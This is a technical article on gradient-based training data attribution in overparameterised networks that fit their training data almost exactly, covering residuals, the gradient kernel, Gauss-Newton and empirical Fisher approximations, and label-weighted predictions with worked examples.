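# Gradient-Based Training Data Attribution in Networks That Fit Their Training Data Almost Exactly

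## Training examples, gradients and networks that fit their data exactly

Training data attribution methods take a trained model and one of its outputs, and score every training example by how much the output depends on it. For example, if an image classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs assigns a new photograph to the class "ship", an engineer can use the scores to see which of the 50,000 that prediction depends on. Engineers also use the scores to find mislabelled images, trace errors to the data behind them, and detect examples that an attacker has planted. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives of the trained model, without retraining it for each example. But many networks fit their training data almost exactly, and a close fit changes what those derivatives contain.

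### The removal effect and its cost

The most direct way to measure an example's importance is to remove it. The engineer retrains the classifier without photograph i and compares the old and new outputs for the ship. The difference is the removal effect, which much of the literature calls the leave-one-out effect. In their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace it to the regression diagnostics of the early 1980s.

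Measuring the removal effect for every example takes n + 1 trained models, where n is the number of examples, so 50,001 for the classifier above. That is enough only if training is deterministic. In practice the starting parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run, and the resulting variation in the output can hide the effect of a single photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating one removal effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes a number of models proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ takes four times as many models.

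Retraining a language model once for each example is infeasible, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026). They also report growing doubt about the removal effect as a target, even when it is computed exactly, because it is very sensitive to the randomness of training and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. In response, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and studies how that distribution shifts when the data change. *MAGIC* (2025) broadens the task to predicting a model's behaviour from the choice of training data, with the removal of one example as the smallest possible change.

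### The loss gradient as a product of two factors

Some notation is needed from here on. A network has adjustable parameters, which together form a vector θ. For an input x it computes an output f(x; θ), taken here as a single number; a classifier with ten classes has ten such outputs. Training example i consists of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. The loss ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) measures how badly the output fits the label, and training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the n examples. The residual is the output minus the label:

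rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ

If θ₋ᵢ stands for the parameters that training reaches without example i, the removal effect of example i on the output at x is

f(x; θ₋ᵢ) − f(x; θ)

Gradient-based methods mostly start from the gradient of an example's loss, the vector of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. The loss depends on the parameters only through the output, so the chain rule splits this gradient in two:

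∇ℓᵢ = ℓ′(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) × ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

The first factor is one number, the slope of the loss in the output. The second is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it describes how the output at xᵢ would respond to a small change in each parameter. The label does not enter it. For the squared loss ½(f − y)² the slope is simply the residual, which gives

∇ℓᵢ = rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) sets out the same split for other common losses, though it defines the residual with the opposite sign. For the two-class logistic loss, the predicted probability minus the 0-or-1 label takes the residual's place. Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers with many classes, has one residual for each class.

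Suppose two photographs have output gradients of equal length, but the residual is 0.5 for one and 0.001 for the other. Their loss gradients then differ in length by a factor of 500, although the network's output is equally sensitive to its parameters for both.

### Overparameterisation and interpolation

An overparameterised network has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training set. Such a network can often interpolate, meaning that it fits every training label exactly. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, write this condition as f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all i. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, note that numerical limits on computers rule out a perfect fit even for linear systems, so they use f(xᵢ) ≈ yᵢ. Near-interpolation means that every output lies within a small stated error of its label.

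Statisticians long regarded interpolation as a fault because real labels contain noise, and they expected a function that passes through every noisy label to predict badly on new data. Belkin and colleagues quote a passage from a standard textbook rejecting a procedure because it may interpolate the data and "hence is not a reasonable estimate".

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the best-known experiments against this view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and then trained the same networks on the same images with random labels. The table gives their results without weight decay or random cropping, two common ways to reduce overfitting. Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, and the other two are fully connected.

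| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

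Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy stays at 10%, the level expected from guessing. The networks still memorised the training labels, and Inception did so with unchanged training settings. With true labels, Inception fit the training data just as completely but also classified almost 86% of unseen images correctly. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

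Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped as in their experiments to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this requires 102,352 weights, a small fraction of the number in any of the four networks. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) studies two-layer networks in the "neural tangent" approximation, which replaces the network by its linear expansion around the starting parameters. It shows that such a network can fit arbitrary labels exactly once the number of neurons times the input dimension exceeds the number of examples by a logarithmic factor.

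Kernel methods behave similarly. They predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel, and can fit the training data exactly by solving a linear system. Zhang and colleagues did this for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 1.2% test error with every training label fitted. Adding regularisation did not help. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) extended the observation to six real and two synthetic datasets, with good test results even when the labels were heavily corrupted. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a 2015 finding that test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 kept falling as networks grew past the size needed for zero training error.

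Theoretical results are more mixed than the early experiments. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* finds that interpolation can be optimal when the input dimension and the number of examples grow together. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) gives an unfavourable lower bound on error and extends it to very wide two-layer networks trained indefinitely. The two papers make different assumptions about dimension, so their results need not conflict. Attribution does not require resolving this question, because the size of the residuals depends on how well the network fits the training set, not on its test accuracy.

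An accuracy of 100% in the table is a weaker condition than interpolation, because a classifier gets an image right when the correct class has the largest output, even if that output is some way from the label.

### The gradient kernel

The second factor of the loss gradient, the output gradient, gives networks a kernel of their own. The gradient kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their output gradients:

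K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

The inner product of the gradients of a network's output at two inputs, taken with respect to its parameters, is also known as the neural tangent kernel. A large positive value means that a parameter change that raises the output at one input tends to raise it at the other.

The two-parameter model f(x; a, b) = ax + b illustrates this. Its derivative is x with respect to a and 1 with respect to b, so the output gradient at x is (x, 1) and K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. Suppose the two training examples are x = 1 with label 1 and x = 3 with label 4, and we want the prediction at x = 2. The kernel between 2 and 1 is 3, and the kernel between 2 and 3 is 7.

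Training starts at a = b = 0, where the residuals are −1 and −4. A gradient step of size 0.01 on a single example, under squared loss, changes the output at x = 2 by −0.01 times the residual times the kernel. The first example changes the output by +0.03 and the second by +0.28. The second has more effect because the model misses its label by more and its gradient is better aligned with the gradient at x = 2.

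At the end of training, the line passes through both points, with a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, and the prediction at x = 2 is 2.5. If we remove the second example and retrain, infinitely many lines pass through the remaining point. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the shortest parameter vector, a property that Zhang and colleagues derive for linear models in general. That line has a = b = 0.5 and predicts 1.5 at x = 2, so the removal effect is −1.0. Removing the first example instead gives a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, a prediction of 2.8, and a removal effect of +0.3.

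The kernel stays the same throughout training in this linear model, but in a real network it changes with the parameters θ because the output gradients depend on them. In a suitable limit of large width, however, the kernel barely changes, and *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* uses this to approximate the fully trained network by kernel interpolation.

### Methods, a common score and the central difficulty

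Hammoudeh and Lowd divide attribution methods into retraining and gradient-based methods. Retraining methods fit many models on different subsets of the data and compare their outputs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, say that accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Influence functions estimate the removal effect from the derivative of the trained solution with respect to one example's weight in the loss. TracIn adds up products of loss gradients at checkpoints saved during training. TRAK approximates the network by a kernel machine and applies a formula from logistic regression. Unrolling differentiates the final model through the training steps. It may match the removal effect more closely but, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, scales poorly when there are many predictions to explain.

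Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodelling score to compare such methods. The evaluator draws equally sized random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records each model's output for one test input. The evaluator then predicts each output by summing the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded and predicted outputs, usually averaged over many test inputs. In practice, 100 to 500 trained models are enough. Because the measure depends only on ranks, dividing every attribution score by 1,000 does not change it. Geertsema and Geertsema object that it therefore cannot detect attribution scores that have shrunk towards zero.

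This shrinkage is the central difficulty for networks that fit their data almost exactly. In the two-parameter model, both residuals are zero at the end of training, so both loss gradients are zero vectors. Any score that multiplies the final loss gradient by a finite quantity is therefore zero for both examples, even though the true removal effects are −1.0 and +0.3.

An example with zero residual can also be redundant. If we add a third example at x = 2 with label 2.5, it lies on the fitted line. Any two of the three points now determine the line, so removing any one of them has no effect, yet the residuals are still zero. Final loss gradients alone therefore cannot distinguish a training set in which each example matters from one in which each is redundant.

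Geertsema and Geertsema explain the problem by noting that, to first order, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its label to the model's current output. If the model already fits the label, the two are equal, so the influence function predicts no change. The residual, which is the difference between the label and the output, is also a factor in TRAK's formula and in each checkpoint term of TracIn, though it may still be large at early checkpoints.

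Problems appear well before the fit is exact. Geertsema and Geertsema took an MNIST classifier that gave its training images' true classes a median probability of about 0.92, changed labels slightly and refitted it. Influence functions predicted shifts with about a tenth of the spread of the real ones. They do not consider this an error in influence functions, because these measure sensitivity to an example's weight, not its label. But the residual is the part of the loss gradient that reflects how much the model can still learn from an example, and after successful training it is close to zero whether the example was needed or redundant.

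## Checking whether training labels can stand in for model outputs

Many attribution formulas use the network's outputs on its own training examples. When the network fits those examples closely, an engineer can replace the outputs with the labels, which are known in advance and do not depend on the parameters. The replacement is exact when the network interpolates the data, meaning that every output equals its label. When the fit is close but not exact, the error depends on how far each output is from its label and on how the formula uses the outputs.

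### From losses to output gaps

The check starts by computing the loss on each training example separately, using the final parameters. The loss printed during training is not enough, because it is averaged over examples and usually over many training steps, during which the parameters change.

The engineer then converts each loss ℓ into an output gap, the absolute value of the residual r. The squared loss is ½r², so the gap is √(2ℓ), and a loss of 0.0001 means a gap of 0.014. Cross-entropy is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label, so p is e^(−ℓ) and the gap is 1 − e^(−ℓ). A binary classifier normally computes p from a single unbounded number, the logit, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)).

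| Loss on one example | Squared loss: gap | Cross-entropy: label probability | Cross-entropy: gap in probability | Cross-entropy: binary logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

When cross-entropy loss is small, the gap between the label and the model's output probability is almost equal to the loss. Under squared loss, a loss 100 times smaller means a gap only 10 times smaller. The gaps can be large even at perfect training accuracy. For example, if a ten-class classifier gives the correct label of a training image a probability of 0.11 and splits the rest equally among the other nine classes, it classifies the image correctly, but its cross-entropy loss on that image is 2.2.

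A mean loss close to zero does not guarantee a close fit on every example. A mean of 0.001 over 50,000 examples is a total loss of 50, which could all come from one example. Under squared loss with the usual factor of ½, that example's output would be 10 away from its label. Under cross-entropy, the model would give its label a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Less extreme cases are more likely, such as 500 examples with a loss of 0.1 each, which could produce the same mean. The check should therefore include the largest gap between output and label and the upper percentiles, as well as the mean.

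The examples with the largest gaps between label and output are often the ones an attribution is meant to find. *CTRL* (2022), a method for detecting label errors, records the loss of every example at every epoch (one pass through the training data). On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 17% of the labels corrupted, the wrongly labelled images had a clearly higher average loss than the others for most of training. The loss curves also differed between classes, so it helps to examine the gaps by class.

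The right threshold depends on the use. Gaps of 0.014 may matter if an engineer wants to detect a change of 0.01 in a prediction, but they probably do not matter for a change of 0.5.

### Which output the label approximates

In a two-class classifier, a label of 1 approximates the probability but not the logit. At a loss of 0.01, replacing the probability with the label causes an error of 0.01, while replacing the logit with the label causes an error of 3.6. Further training increases the second error, because the logit grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. With more than two classes, the probabilities do not determine the logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Anyone using a formula from the literature therefore needs to know whether it contains probabilities or logits.

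Labels can sometimes describe logits up to a common scale. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2023) studies linear classifiers with labels of −1 and +1 and at least as many input dimensions as examples. The losses it covers approach zero only as the output grows without limit, so the weights never converge under gradient descent, although their direction does. Lai and Muthukumar prove that in sufficiently high dimensions this direction is close to that of the shortest weight vector that fits the ±1 labels exactly. For losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, the two directions are the same if the data meet a further condition.

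When the directions coincide, every training logit is the same positive multiple of its label. To test for this, an engineer can multiply each logit by its ±1 label and check whether the products are nearly equal. The theorem covers only linear models, so this test is necessary for deep networks.

### Training choices that keep a gap open

Label smoothing is one of several common practices that prevent a close fit even in a network with ample capacity. It replaces a classifier's 0-or-1 targets with less extreme ones. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that fits these targets perfectly still has a gap of 0.09 from the original label. Its loss is 0.50 rather than zero, and the usual conversion from loss to label probability would wrongly give 0.61. The engineer should use the smoothed targets in the formula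 and compare the outputs with them directly. Ma and colleagues note that interpolation also applies to losses with a non-zero minimum if each example's minimum is subtracted.

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the total loss, where λ sets its strength. At a minimum the gradients of the penalty and the loss cancel, which under squared loss means

Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ) = −λθ

With a penalty, the residuals cannot all be zero unless all the parameters are zero. The two-parameter model ax + b from the previous section fitted the labels 1 and 4 exactly, but a penalty with λ = 0.1 moves its outputs to 1.11 and 3.92.

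*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) analyses a similar penalty, on the distance from the starting parameters, in very wide two-layer networks. If K is the matrix of gradient-kernel values between training examples and y is the vector of labels, the paper's formula for the trained network implies that the residuals are −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y. The penalty therefore affects some label patterns more than others. When λ is 1, the network leaves 1% of the labels' magnitude unfitted if they follow an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 99, but half if the eigenvalue is 1. Even a weak penalty can therefore leave large gaps between labels and outputs along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

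With data augmentation, the network trains on altered copies of each image, such as random crops. It may never process the original image, and some crops may leave out the labeled object. The gap between the label and the model's output can differ between the copies and the original, so the engineer should measure it on whichever inputs the attribution formula uses.

Early stopping ends training when results on held-out data stop improving, which may happen while many residuals are still large. Ma and colleagues mention that some practitioners instead reach a near-perfect fit and then add regularisation, which would make a check done before that last stage out of date. Pretrained language models usually fail the check because their training loss stays well above zero.

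### What the substitution does to a formula

If a formula adds up training outputs with fixed weights, replacing the outputs with labels changes the result by the weighted sum of the residuals. This error is small when the residuals are small, and the next section gives a bound on it.

A formula that depends on the residual itself behaves very differently. Replacing the output with the label sets the residual to zero, and the answer becomes zero with it. Zhang and Zhang give a clear example. They consider the standard influence-function estimate of how the loss on a test example changes when one training example is removed. As the network grows wider, the estimate approaches

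α × (test residual) × (residual at training example i)

where α depends on the kernel and on λ. The exact change in the kernel model has a similar leading term, but the last factor is the residual at xᵢ of a model trained without example i. There is also a second term, ½α² times the square of this held-out residual.

In the two-parameter model without the penalty, the prediction at x = 2 is the average of the two labels, so α is 0.5 for both examples. A line trained without the second example gives 2 at x = 3, where the label is 4, so the held-out residual is −2. Multiplying this by α gives −1.0, the same removal effect that retraining gave earlier. The full model's residual at x = 3 is zero, so using it instead would give a removal effect of zero. A label also cannot replace a network's output at an early checkpoint, before the network has learned the example.

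### The Gauss-Newton split

Formulas that contain the Hessian need more care. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the parameters, and influence functions use its inverse. Differentiating the loss gradient ℓ′ ∇f(xᵢ) once more gives two parts:

∇²ℓᵢ = ℓ″ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f(xᵢ)

Here ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss in the output, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output in the parameters. Summed over the training set, the left-hand part is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For squared loss ℓ″ is 1 and ℓ′ is the residual, so the total Hessian is

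H = Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ)

The residual-weighted sum is zero when the network fits every label exactly. Putting labels in place of outputs therefore turns the Hessian into the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is easier to compute and has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the output. If no ∇²f(xᵢ) has a norm above β, the norm of the residual-weighted sum is at most β times the sum of the gaps between labels and outputs. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a bound in the same two quantities for a wider class of losses.

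Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, point out that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Hessian one would get after replacing the network with its linear expansion around the current parameters. This replacement removes the part of the Hessian that contains all the information about how the output gradients change. They show that this part can affect training considerably, even though it disappears at an interpolating minimum.

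Even a small residual can change the Hessian in an important way, by turning a flat direction into one that curves downwards. Take the model f = abx with one example, x = 1 and y = 1. At a = 1.1 and b = 1, the output is 1.1 and the residual is 0.1. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 2.21 and 0, whereas the full Hessian has eigenvalues of about 2.31 and −0.10.

Flat directions are common in overparameterised networks. Each output of each example adds at most one direction of curvature to the Gauss-Newton matrix. The small Inception network in the previous section had about 1.65 million parameters but only 500,000 outputs on its training set, so at least 1.1 million directions have no Gauss-Newton curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites several studies in which the Gauss-Newton part typically dominates the Hessian's largest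 eigenvalues. This is only partly reassuring for influence functions, because they use the inverse of the Hessian, which gives the most weight to its smallest eigenvalues. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the Hessian is often singular or indefinite when training stops early, and recommends the Gauss-Newton matrix with damping, a positive constant added to the diagonal.

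In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how the substitution affects the accuracy of influence scores. They trained an eight-layer network on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They then computed influence scores with the exact Hessian and with a series of increasingly crude approximations, from the Gauss-Newton matrix to K-FAC, which reduces computation by treating each layer separately and factorising its curvature. They compared the scores with the results of about 5,000 retrainings per setting.

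| Training epochs | Gauss-Newton step: share of total approximation error | Gauss-Newton step: share of total fall in linear datamodelling score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.52% | 71.59% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 19.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 5.19% |

After 10 epochs, a small part of the error in the matrix accounted for most of the loss in attribution quality. By 1,000 epochs, the substitution barely reduced attribution quality, and the later steps towards K-FAC caused nearly all the remaining loss. The network had only 16 neurons per layer, and Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models.

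With cross-entropy loss, two classes and the logit as the output, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has weight ℓ″ = p(1 − p), where p is the label's probability, and the neglected part has a weight of size 1 − p. At p = 0.99, these weights are 0.0099 and 0.01. Both go to zero as the fit improves, but their ratio approaches 1, so a close fit makes the neglected part small in absolute terms but not relative to the Gauss-Newton part. The neglected part can be relatively small only because of the network's properties, such as great width, which makes the output nearly linear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues list this near-linearity as a separate reason for the approximation to hold.

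### Fisher against empirical Fisher

The Gauss-Newton matrix has a close relative that puts the training labels to a less safe use. For a model that assigns probabilities to labels, the Fisher information matrix averages over labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions:

F = Σᵢ E[∇log p(y | xᵢ) ∇log p(y | xᵢ)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model

For cross-entropy and squared loss, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Dauphin and colleagues explain why: when the labels come from the model, the slope of the loss averages to zero, and the slope-weighted part of the Hessian disappears. The empirical Fisher uses each training label instead of the random draws:

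F̃ = Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)ᵀ

This is convenient because ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is just the loss gradient with its sign reversed, which the engineer often already has. (In some of the statistics literature, "empirical Fisher" means the matrix F above, as Kunstner and colleagues warn.)

A close fit seems to justify the replacement. In a two-class classifier with a label probability of 0.99, a label drawn from the model matches the training label 99% of the time. But the gradient of the log-probability is the drawn label minus p, times the gradient of the logit, and its size depends heavily on whether the labels match. For a training label of 1:

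| Drawn label | Probability | Squared factor | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (match) | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| 0 (mismatch) | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.009801 |

The Fisher matrix multiplies ∇f∇fᵀ by the sum of the two contributions, 0.0099. The empirical Fisher multiplies it by 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. Mismatches are rare, but they provide 99% of the Fisher matrix, and the empirical Fisher omits them.

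In general, the Fisher factor is p(1 − p) and the empirical factor is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. Their ratio is p/(1 − p), which is 9 at p = 0.9 and 999 at p = 0.999. The error grows as the fit improves and differs between examples, so rescaling the whole matrix cannot correct it. Under squared loss, the Fisher factor is 1 and the empirical factor is r², where r is the gap between the model's output and the label. For a gap of 0.014, the empirical factor is 0.0002.

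When a classifier interpolates its training data, both factors go to zero and so does their difference, but attribution uses the inverse of the matrix, for which the ratio matters. The usual defence of using training labels, that the two matrices converge when the model fits the data well, is therefore correct only in a narrow sense. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) traces a version of this defence in work on training networks on one task after another. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, still replaces model outputs with training labels, on the grounds that the correct label matters most for the loss. That is true of the loss, but for a well-fitted example the Fisher matrix comes almost entirely from the other labels.

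Kunstner and colleagues give two conditions for using training labels in place of model outputs. The model must be able to reproduce the true distribution of labels, including any randomness in them, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover that distribution. An overparameterised network that fits every training label does not meet the second condition. High accuracy does not guarantee that the substitution will work. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels, was reliable for the correctly specified model, which had 73% accuracy, but not for the misspecified models, which had at least 85%.

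Most of the experimental evidence comes from natural gradient descent, a training method that multiplies the loss gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. In one regression problem, Kunstner and colleagues found that the two matrices produced updates in almost opposite directions. They suggest that the empirical Fisher has worked well in practice because it helps training adapt to gradient noise, a benefit unrelated to curvature.

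In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem in 15 larger setups, mostly fine-tuning of pretrained language models. They showed that an empirical Fisher update reduces the loss by about the same amount on every example, however well the network already fits it. Well-fitted examples therefore influence the update far too much, and the imbalance grows during training. On an image classification task, training with the empirical Fisher reached 31.0% test accuracy, compared with 92.8% when the Fisher was estimated using labels sampled from the model.

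Their correction divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its loss gradient with respect to the logits. With a single output, that squared length is the squared residual, so dividing by it leaves ∇f∇fᵀ. The corrected version reached 94.3% on the same task.

The empirical Fisher, which uses training labels in place of model outputs, would also distort attribution scores when residuals are small. For one example and one parameter, with an output gradient of 1 and a squared-loss residual of 0.01, the loss gradient is 0.01. Multiplying it by the inverse of the Gauss-Newton matrix (here 1) gives 0.01, while using the empirical Fisher (here 0.01² = 0.0001) gives 100. As the residual shrinks, the Gauss-Newton result goes to zero and the empirical Fisher result grows without limit, even though the example's importance has not changed.

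There is little direct evidence from attribution. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tried the empirical Fisher in an attribution method for models that process images and text. It left the test gradient almost unchanged, with an alignment of 0.987. The matrix was estimated from only 32 examples in a space of about 600 million parameters, so damping dominated nearly every direction. This shows that a small sample is inadequate, but the experiment did not test the effect of replacing sampled labels with training labels.

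Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing one label per example from the model, which gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation as the empirical version. Near interpolation this estimate becomes noisy, because it depends almost entirely on the few draws that differ from the training labels. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the training label of each of 50,000 two-class examples, about 500 draws will differ. At 0.9999, about five will.

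When a classifier has few classes, a better option is to compute the gradient for every possible label and weight each one by its predicted probability. van de Ven compared this exact computation with two alternatives in a method that uses the Fisher matrix to protect parameters important to earlier tasks. On CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks, exact computation gave 84.9% accuracy, sampling one label per example gave 83.8%, and the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels, gave 83.3%. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so these differences are at most suggestive. On MNIST, the best results were equal. Exact computation on only 500 examples per task still reached 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and took less time than either alternative, so van de Ven advises using fewer examples before switching to a cruder formula.

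## Writing a prediction as a weighted sum of training labels

If a network's output is linear in its parameters, its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its outputs on the training examples, plus a term that depends on its output before training. When the network fits its training data closely, an engineer can replace those outputs with the labels to see how much each label contributes to the prediction. Real networks are not linear in their parameters, so for them the result is an approximation.

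### The minimum-norm solution

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace a network with its linear expansion around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · ω, where ω = θ − θ₀

Here f₀(x) is the output before training and ω is the change in the parameters. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training examples' output gradients to ω. Because ω starts at zero, it is always a combination of those gradients:

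ω = Σⱼ aⱼ ∇f₀(xⱼ)

Substituting this into the expansion turns the products of gradients into values of the gradient kernel. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training examples, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and each training example, and f₀(X) the vector of starting outputs on the training set. Training then changes the outputs on the training set by Ka. To fit every label, this change must equal y − f₀(X), so a = K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)) if K has an inverse. The prediction at any x is therefore

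f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

An overparameterised model has many other solutions that fit the labels. Each is ω plus a vector perpendicular to all the training gradients, so it is longer than ω. Gradient descent thus finds the solution with the smallest parameter change, called the minimum-norm solution.

The label weights are the entries of w(x) = K⁻¹k(x). In terms of these weights, the prediction is

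f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ + [f₀(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x) f₀(xᵢ)]

If the starting outputs are close to zero, the bracket is too, and the prediction is a sum of labels times label weights. The weights depend on the inputs and the starting parameters but not on the labels.

In the two-parameter model ax + b, with training inputs 1 and 3, K has rows (2, 4) and (4, 10), and k(2) is (3, 7). Both label weights at x = 2 are 0.5, so with labels 1 and 4 the prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, as before.

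### Why the starting output matters

A randomly initialised network may not start with outputs near zero, even if it is very wide. Lee and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit the starting outputs follow a Gaussian distribution around zero. With squared loss, the sum of labels times label weights is then the average prediction over many random starts, and any single network can differ from it. Zhang and Zhang keep the difference small by drawing the initial first-layer weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. In their networks, this gives starting outputs of about 0.007 in size, compared with labels of −1 and +1. If the starting outputs are not small, the engineer can save the starting parameters and compute the bracket.

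Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, whose outputs f₀ are usually far from zero. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) assumes in its theory that an infinitely wide pretrained model with a suitable prompt solves the new task before any fine-tuning. In that case y − f₀(X) is zero, so the fine-tuning examples contribute nothing to the prediction. Dropping f₀ would credit those examples with what the model learned in pretraining.

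This error can occur in the two-parameter model. Suppose training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and the only example is x = 1 with label 1. The model already fits the example, so training leaves its prediction at x = 2 unchanged at 2. But the label weight is 3/2, so the formula without f₀ gives a prediction of 1.5 and attributes all of it to an example that had no effect.

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) applies the kernel idea to attribution for fine-tuned language models. It computes the gradient kernel at the pretrained weights and uses kernel regression instead of fine-tuning the model repeatedly.

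### The error from using labels

A close fit is not necessary for the prediction to be a weighted sum of training outputs. Gradient descent keeps ω a combination of training gradients at every step, so the linear model satisfies

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ))

whenever training stops. Replacing f(xᵢ) with yᵢ gives the label formula, and subtracting one from the other gives its error:

actual output − label formula = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) rᵢ

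where rᵢ is the residual of example i. The size of the error is at most the largest gap between an output and its label, multiplied by the sum of the absolute label weights. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, as in the two-parameter model at x = 2, the error cannot exceed the largest gap. Otherwise it can be much larger.

Two training examples that are nearly duplicates show how. Suppose each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.99 with the other, and a test point has kernel values of 0.6 and 0.5 with them. The label weights are

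w₁ = (0.6 − 0.99 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.28

w₂ = (0.5 − 0.99 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ −4.72

If the training residuals are 0.01 and −0.01, the error is 5.28 × 0.01 + 4.72 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ten times the size of either residual.

The weights are large because the model has to fit a steep slope through two almost identical inputs. The matrix K has eigenvalue 1.99 for the sum of the two outputs and 0.01 for their difference. The test point's two kernel values differ by 0.1, and inverting K divides that difference by 0.01, so the two label weights differ by 10.

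We would also expect the residuals to have opposite signs here. Under gradient descent with a small step size, the part of the residuals along an eigenvector shrinks at a rate proportional to that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the difference between the two residuals takes 199 times as long to halve as their sum. When training stops, the remaining error is likely to lie mostly in this difference, the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

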